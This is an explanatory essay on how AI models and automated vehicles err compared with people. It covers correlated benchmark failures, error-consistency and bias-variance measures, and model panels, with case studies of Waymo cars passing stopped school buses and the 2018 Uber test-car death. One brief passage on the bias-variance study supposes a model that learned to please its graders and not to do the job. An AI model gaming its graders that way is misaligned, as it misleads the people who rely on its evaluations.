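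An examiner therefore learns little about a strong model from one question on each skill, whereas a driving examiner who watches someone make three good left turns can reasonably expect a fourth. The weaker models fail more like a human pupil. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite passes 18.6% of families, more than twice the 7.7% expected if its failures were unrelated, so its errors cluster around skills it lacks.

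Different models, however, often fail on the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for an average of 61% of the wrong answers, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. The 18 models together got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries, while the other three prompts combined accounted for 11 wrong answers. Something about that prompt causes models from competing companies to fail, though human checkers found nothing unusual in it.

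Schneier and Sanders claimed that AI errors, unlike human ones, do not cluster around particular topics. *Humanity's First Exam* supports this claim within a family of nearly identical prompts, where success on one prompt does little to guarantee success on another. The claim is wrong across types of task, however, because errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). A hospital or an airline could use these patterns to decide which tasks to withhold from a model, but a few good answers would not be enough to clear a model for a task.

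### What people find hard and what models find hard

The raters scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following prompts (76%) and highest on visual ones (84%). The models scored 98% on the mathematical prompts and 83% on the visual ones. When the team ranked 19 subcategories by difficulty, the human and model rankings had a correlation of −0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Logical deduction was the hardest subcategory for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

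The comparison is weakened by a mismatch in coverage, since the human figures include all 315 candidate seeds, even those the team later dropped as too hard or unclear, while the model figures include only the 136 it kept. Selecting prompts that models fail may also have helped produce the negative correlation. Models seldom fail at arithmetic, so writers have to make arithmetic prompts fiddly to cause errors, and people also make mistakes on fiddly prompts. Models can fail on very simple pictures, however. The −0.64 correlation is therefore good evidence that people and models have different weak spots, but it is a poor measure of how much they differ across ordinary work.

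The human errors were not always sensible. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of four raters answered with a real treaty. Three of four left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the raters and four to faults in the prompts.

Some of the models' errors also resemble human ones. In 8% of their wrong answers, they accepted a false premise, as the raters did with the treaty, or gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key detail the team had changed. The nurse who gave co-codamol out of habit made a similar error. Smaller models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one, which in a person would count as a slip. An AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the models tested, sorted the wrong answers by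 cause. A second AI judge, from Google, agreed with it on 84% of cases, so the broad proportions are probably sound.

Users can set how much reasoning a model does before it answers, which is similar to the "available time" that analysts rate when they estimate human error. Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its family pass^4 on mathematical prompts from 55.1% to 97.5%, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. The mathematical gain is roughly what a manager would expect from letting staff double-check their sums. The small visual gain is odder, because a person who miscounts mugs can usually correct the mistake by looking again.

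Few of the wrong answers included a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The team did not check how often the models hedge when they are right, so even the 39% may reflect a cautious style more than an ability to identify unreliable answers.

None of the tasks is safety-critical. Errors in counting and position are still worrying, because surgical teams count instruments and controllers read positions off a display. But the benchmark tested general-purpose models, mostly on computer-generated pictures. A system trained on millions of X-rays or hours of driving may have quite different weak spots, and finding them would require testing it on its own job.

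### Measuring whether two deciders fail together

Averages by subcategory can hide differences in which cases are missed. Two readers might both find 90% of tumours but miss entirely different ones. Researchers compare errors case by case using error consistency, which measures how much more often two decision makers fail on the same items than their accuracies would produce by chance. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann adapted this measure from Cohen's kappa, a statistic psychologists had long used to compare raters.

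The calculation starts with the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two deciders have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, they are both right or both wrong on this share of cases:

expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

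Suppose two deciders are each right on 95% of cases. By chance they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), which is 0.47. This small increase in agreement means many more shared errors. In 1,000 cases each decider makes 50 errors, and they share 25 of them at a kappa of 0.47, compared with two or three by chance. A kappa of 0 means that errors coincide only as often as chance predicts, and a negative kappa means that each decider tends to be right where the other is wrong.

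In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image classifiers. In one experiment the pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.33. The kappa between people and the networks examined most closely was 0.07 to 0.08, barely above chance. Two networks with quite different designs, one of them modelled on the primate brain, had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, more than twice the average for pairs of people.

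Those networks are now outdated, but newer types still make different errors from people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, March 2026) compared 31 image models with people on blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted photographs. It grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy, to compare models on pictures that people found equally hard. Models trained on both pictures and text had the most human-like errors overall. Convolutional networks, the older type, erred more like people than vision transformers did on moderately distorted pictures, but less like people on badly distorted ones. Under heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people fell almost to zero. No type of model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another.

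The vision transformers were often the more accurate models on clear pictures, but they made the least human-like errors under moderate distortion. Higher accuracy evidently doesn't make a model's remaining errors more human-like. None of the 31 models was a current frontier model, so the study doesn't show how the models in *Humanity's First Exam* would compare.

A low kappa is not obviously bad. Xu and colleagues argue that people can better predict and accept a model that errs as they do, but a designer of layered defences would want a model whose errors differ from people's. Such errors make the model hard to supervise, but they can also make it a useful second reader, provided that the person still looks at every case independently. How much a person and a model together will miss depends on their error rates as well as on how much their errors overlap.

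### Consistent errors and random ones

A model can also disagree with itself. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again is useless, whereas if its wrong answers are scattered, a vote among several tries may fix them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January, split errors into these two parts using an old statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance

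Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

In a coding test, for example, each attempt scores 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. A model that passes half the time has an average score of 0.5, so its squared bias and variance are both 0.25, and half its error is random. A model that always fails has an error of 1, all of it bias. A model that fails one time in ten has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so 90% of its error is random. By this measure, a rare failure counts as mostly random, even if some hidden feature of the situation triggers it every time.

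The researchers tested models from 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI should behave. Each model usually answered every question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random.

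Harder questions usually come with longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer half had a clearly larger random share, even though both halves were about equally accurate. So difficulty alone does not explain the effect, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger of these models, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there steadily.

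Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at hard, long tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion is broad, given that the tasks they studied mostly have a known right answer and a well-chosen training objective. They concede that consistent errors could dominate where trainers reward the wrong thing. For example, a model that learned to please its graders instead of doing the job would fail the same way every time.

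The best models' results on *Humanity's First Exam* support the finding for easy tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8% of single tries right and has a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four tries right. The three extra tries barely help because its few errors recur nearly every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improves from 68.7% with one try to 83.6% with four. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

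The two parts need different safeguards. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change the bias. For the model that passes half the time, averaging five answers would cut the random part from 0.25 to 0.05 and leave the consistent part at 0.25. Averaging also has to happen before anyone acts on an answer, for example before a pump delivers a dose.

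Investigators can reproduce a consistent error by repeating the case, which lets them study it and confirm a repair, but every copy of the model is likely to make the same error. A random error may not recur when they repeat the case, much as the drug pump in the Institute of Medicine's case worked perfectly when the hospital tested it.

### Errors that different models share

If asking one model again doesn't help, a hospital might ask a second model from another company. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often different models err together. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 among the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, so the errors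 of two of the best models may not differ much.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

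9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Nine models gave about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Human panels were worth roughly 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, which favours people.

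The best single model did about as well as the panel or better, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same when it put legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which one.

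Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models and found 17 that every model got wrong. That is 5.2%, about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs would predict. No method that picks one of the models' answers could have solved those 17. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Shared failures became more common when Chen removed the answer options from a set of multiple-choice science questions, with every model tested failing on the same 12.7% of questions.

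Choosing models with different origins helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 openly available models to judge true and false claims, and trained simple classifiers to infer the models' verdicts from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Two inaccurate models will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated, so a buyer may do better to choose a more accurate second model than one from a different family.

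Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72. If both models accept both claims, they must both have accepted a false one. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten such pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check catches those six errors. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and nobody can tell that it is wrong without knowing the right answer.

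## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses: one fault across a fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs the same software in thousands of robotaxis, so a defect in one car is usually present in all of them. In the autumn of 2025 its cars began driving past stopped school buses. When an American school bus is letting children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for it on a two-lane road without a median.

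### From Atlanta to a second federal investigation

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October after press reports of the incident. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

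Most of the known cases came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed buses 19 times since the school year began (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

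Waymo began sending a software fix to its cars on 5 November and told the district that day that updates were in place, but the rollout took until 17 November. The district replied that five of the 19 violations had happened since 5 November. Those five do not prove that the fix failed, because some cars did not have it yet. Violations after the rollout are harder to excuse, because every car had the fix by then. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24. The pace had slowed from about 1.5 violations a week to 0.6, though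 the second period included the Christmas holidays.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's response that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The company has also consistently said that none of the incidents involved a collision.

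NHTSA's finding shows that the fix did not end the problem, but not whether incidents became rarer. Most incidents could fall after the fix even if they had become much rarer, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the period after it lasted almost a year. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out a rate. Waymo's claim also has gaps, because the period since March includes the summer holidays and a citation usually needs a camera or a police officer. But cameras on Austin's school buses recorded 24 violations in the five months to mid-January. If the same buses have recorded none since March, the cars have improved a good deal.

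### How one software release changed every car

Waymo explains the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, and widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of its way.

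In a person this would count as a mistake, because the car competently carried out the wrong plan. A nervous learner might also pull away for fear of holding up a bus, but not if they knew why the lights were flashing, since the bus won't move until the children are clear and the door has closed. The older feature is a good example of a latent condition, because it had apparently caused no trouble of this kind until the prediction method changed.

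Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that this defect is the full explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he objects that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed down. The district's head of transport says the same of some of them. The doubt has some support, because Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, but the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Either several violations never led to a citation, or some had another cause that the fix did not address.

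A ticket to a human driver can change only that driver's habits. Koopman quotes an Austin school police official who said that about 98% of the people who received a ticket for passing a bus in the first semester did not receive a second. A ticket to Waymo has no effect on its cars until engineers release new software, which then changes all of them. Waymo corrected its whole fleet eight weeks after the first incident it knows of, faster than a carmaker could if it had to ask owners to visit a garage.

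The same mechanism had spread the fault. Waymo's fleet lost some of its ability to deal with school buses within weeks because engineers had changed something else, whereas an experienced driver does not lose that ability so quickly.

Releasing software to a few cars first is an obvious precaution, but it would have struggled to catch this fault. Koopman puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 200 cars, and the district recorded 1.5 violations a week. Ten trial cars would have produced

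10 × 1.5 / 200 = 0.075 violations a week

or about one every 13 weeks. A trial of that size could have run for a whole summer and autumn and found nothing. Testing the new release deliberately against stopped buses, on a closed track or in simulation, would have been a better bet.

Waymo has had other fleet-wide problems besides school buses. In May 2026 its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) disclosed that cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA also recorded a recall of 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more recalls, announced at the end of November, one for driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when a police officer signalled. Each apparently covered all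 4,488 of Waymo's cars. Waymo is dealing with the freeway fault for now by keeping every car off freeways. This is crude but effective, and no authority could do the same overnight to every human driver who handles roadworks badly.

### The remote agent who answered "No"

The best-documented violation happened two months after the fix and involved a human error. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the order of events. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through lanes each way and no median. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

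Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

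The agent's answer was wrong, but it is unknown whether the error was a slip, such as pressing the wrong button, or a mistake, such as misreading the picture. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a brief or poor view could mislead even a careful person. The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or how long they had to answer.

School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence in its headline, because the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. "Human error" also leaves out Waymo's design decision, made well before that morning, to let a stopped car that had detected a possible school bus drive on after one word from one person.

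Remote agents are useful because a car that can never move until it is certain will sometimes block a street for no reason. But at a stopped school bus, going too soon could kill a child, and waiting another minute would only have delayed an empty car. Waymo could have required a second agent to agree before the car moved, or kept it stationary until its own cameras had seen the stop arms fold back.

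A second agent would not have been a fully independent check, because both would have been watching the same video. The case also resembles LaGuardia, where the fire crew drove past red lights after the controller had given permission. In both cases, a person further from the danger overrode a working signal.

Remote assistance is officially only advice, and the car remains responsible for the driving, but here the agent's "No" determined what the car did. An agent in this position could easily be blamed, as the safety driver of an Uber test car was after a death in 2018. Yet Waymo wrote the question, chose what the agent could see and decided how much the answer would count. It could also run Reason's substitution test as an actual experiment, by showing the same video to 50 other agents and counting how many say "No". If ten did, the fault would lie mainly in the video or the question.

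NHTSA had spotted the issue before the incident. On 3 December, it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria an agent or a car uses to decide that the car may go.

### Whether people do better around school buses

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that he was confident the company's cars were better than human drivers around school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. The Austin school district alone records a little over 7,000 a year, nearly all by human drivers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) asked whether the outrage at Waymo was out of proportion, and pointed to the far worse records of human drivers. One of the Georgia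 senators who wanted Waymo to pause had co-written a law named after an eight-year-old girl whom a driver killed beside a school bus.

Total violations are not a fair way to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, because there are so many more human drivers. The right measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Peña said that Waymo's cars have thousands of school bus encounters a week, but he gave no exact number or rate. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped bus, but the answer is not public. Nobody has a count of encounters for human drivers.

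The only two comparisons available are rough, per-vehicle ones, and both are unfavourable to Waymo. Koopman divides 24 violations by about 200 cars and gets 12%, against something like 1% of human drivers. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* divides 25 violations by just over 100 Waymo cars and gets about one in four, against one in 263 for other vehicles in greater Austin. Waymo's rate is 12 times as high as the human rate in the first comparison and 65 times as high in the second. The results differ mainly because the two comparisons use different vehicle counts for both Waymo and human drivers.

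Both ratios also ignore mileage. In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that Waymo had about 2,000 cars, which works out to about 1,000 miles per car per week. If a private car does around 250, a Waymo car drives four times as far and has more chances to meet a bus. Dividing by four reduces the ratios to about 3 and 16. These figures are uncertain too, because a robotaxi does many of its miles at night and on weekends, when there are no school buses. Allowing for that would raise the ratios again. Waymo's cars in Austin were probably worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses that autumn, but how much worse is unknown, and the comparison may well have changed since March.

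Koopman also emphasizes that hardly any ticketed human drivers repeat the offence, while Waymo did so many times. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what counts as one driver. Most of Waymo's cars in Austin had no recorded violation, but the software, counted as a single driver, had 24 in five months. It also drove more miles in a week than a person does in a lifetime, so violations per mile or per encounter are a better guide to how dangerous the cars are. Repetition matters for judging whether correction works, and there it makes sense to treat the software as a single driver. The same software repeated the offence after a fix that was supposed to prevent it.

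That nobody was hurt is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that one illegal pass in 20 ended with a car hitting a child, which would be appalling. The chance of 25 passes without a collision would still be

0.95²⁵ = 0.28

or 28%. Waymo says its cars' sensors for avoiding collisions went on working as they passed the buses, which may well have made the real risk far lower, but 25 lucky outcomes cannot establish that.

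### Crashes per mile

Waymo does well on crashes, which are better studied than bus violations. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

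The main difficulty was making the two sets of crashes comparable, because companies have had to report even trivial bumps by driverless cars, while people fail to report around half of their crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private land, crashes with a person driving and events that were not crashes, which left 736. They read the account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

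Of the crashes that passed this test, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.3 crashes per million miles. That was 68% lower than the human rate, which implies about 4 per million for people on the same kinds of road. Judging whether a crash was reportable is subjective, but even if the researchers had missed half of the reportable crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 36% lower than the human one. The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the cars had driven too few miles there for that figure to mean much.

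The study is less informative about the cars now on the road. Its data stop in December 2024, eight months before the release that caused the school bus fault. Koopman argues that miles driven on old software are weak evidence for the safety of new software, and the school bus case supports this, at least for rare situations. In a fleet that drives two million miles a week, a change that made the cars crash more often in ordinary traffic would show up quickly, but one that affects only how they behave around school buses might not. The study also left out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time, so it provides no evidence about how the cars handle the closed lanes that led to the latest recalls. Waymo now claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which is a newer figure but comes from the company itself.

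People also disagree about which human driver to compare robotaxis with. The average in the IIHS study includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in every situation. In a comment on Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a reader objected that cars that are much safer overall would still save many lives, even if they were worse in a few rare cases.

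The Austin school district asked Waymo only to keep its cars off the roads for about eight hours on school days until they were reliable around buses. That would have added some risk, because some of Waymo's passengers would have taken human-driven cars, which crash more often. Weighing that risk against the risk to children would require knowing how often Waymo's cars encounter school buses, and Waymo has that number but the district does not.

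### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign at about 8:30 a.m. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, walked round its front and crossed the road quickly, passing behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent in Novi phoned the emergency services.

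Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If the estimate is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

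But the estimate takes the situation as given, apparently including the speed of 17 mph. A careful driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared, because it was drop-off time near a school, with double-parked cars, other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution in those conditions (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

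A small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. For a car that brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. Waymo's figures put that amount at

17² − 6² = 253

A car going slower than about 15.9 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same spot. The limit where the Waymo car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The 15.9 mph figure is a rough calculation from the company's rounded numbers, and a slower car would also have arrived a moment later, when the girl was somewhere else. Still, it suggests that a human driver who kept to 15 mph a little longer is the better comparison, and Waymo's estimate does not cover that case.

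### Answering for a car with no driver

When a car has no driver, the police have nobody to question at the roadside. In the school bus cases, Waymo's engineers supplied the explanation from the cars' records. In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA demanded video of each incident, the path the car had planned, the movements it had predicted for others and a brief account of why it acted as it did. No investigator could get as much from a human driver's memory. But the company under investigation holds nearly all of the evidence. The NTSB is separately investigating the Austin incidents, which Koopman expected to take one to two years from January 2026, but it can only recommend changes.

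Waymo faced light penalties. Federal law regulates vehicles and leaves the rules for drivers to the states, so it was up to the police in Austin and Atlanta to cite the company. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an automated driving system as the car's operator under traffic law, even when the owner isn't in the car. Austin's tickets cost $300. Even if police had ticketed all 24 violations, Waymo would have owed $7,200. A human driver also gets points on their licence, and Koopman thinks that someone with dozens of such violations would probably have lost it. He could find no comparable state penalty for Waymo. A 2025 Texas law brings the state closer to having one, because it requires driverless operators to hold a state authorisation that the motor vehicle department can suspend.

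The largest penalty NHTSA mentioned in its letter was for failing to answer it fully and on time. Waymo could owe up to $27,874 a day for each violation, to a maximum of about $139 million.

Correction depended mostly on Waymo, which found the defect and updated its cars before it filed the recall. The filing therefore changed nothing on the road, but it put the defect and the promised remedy on public record, which lets NHTSA now ask whether the remedy worked. Outside pressure seems to have played a part. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours and whether it would file a recall. Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to file one. Waymo did not agree to stop driving during school hours. The chief of the school district's police said in WSMV's *Self-driving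 Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company had disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined".

In California, by contrast, a law passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to give the manufacturer of a driverless car a notice of noncompliance when the car breaks a traffic rule. The state's motor vehicle department also issues the permits that companies need and can suspend them, as it did with Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, in 2023. In November 2026, after Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones, the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Nobody had been hurt in those incidents either. Waymo took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country soon afterwards.

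## The Uber test-car death of 2018: blame for the human backup

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving a fully automated test car. Unlike Waymo's robotaxis, this car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. The case is still useful for studying what happens when a company relies on a person to catch a machine's errors. It is little guide to how robotaxis drive today, because Uber rewrote the software after the crash and later sold its self-driving division.

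### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to describe the seconds before the crash. The car was doing 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. It had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away.

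| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
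| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and earlier positions, but each time Herzberg's label changed, it treated her as a new object and discarded those positions. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It therefore never detected that she was walking across the road.

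Labelling her correctly might not have been enough, because the software could not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk unless it kept recognising them as pedestrians and tracking their movement. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's other Volvos of the same model had the same defect because they ran the same system.

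A human driver may also be unsure whether a dark shape ahead is a cyclist or a pedestrian, but would not normally forget which way it was moving after changing their mind about what it was. The car's error was strange in the sense that a competent colleague would struggle to understand it, but it was easy to explain because engineers could trace it to a particular rule in the design.

### Why the car did not brake

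The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false detections would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the safety driver was supposed to take over. No alarm alerted the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even if harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

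The delay was only part of the problem. From the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 metres left when it recognised the emergency, and it was travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance would have taken a steady deceleration of

19.3² / (2 × 22.2) = 8.4 m/s²

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so immediate full braking might just have stopped it in time. But Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². It had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. By a rough calculation, removing the delay but keeping these limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 34 mph.

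The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

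Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. The system was also designed to protect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, reached a similar result on a closed track with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had a technical reason for disabling this safeguard but did not replace it with an equally good one.

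### One driver instead of two

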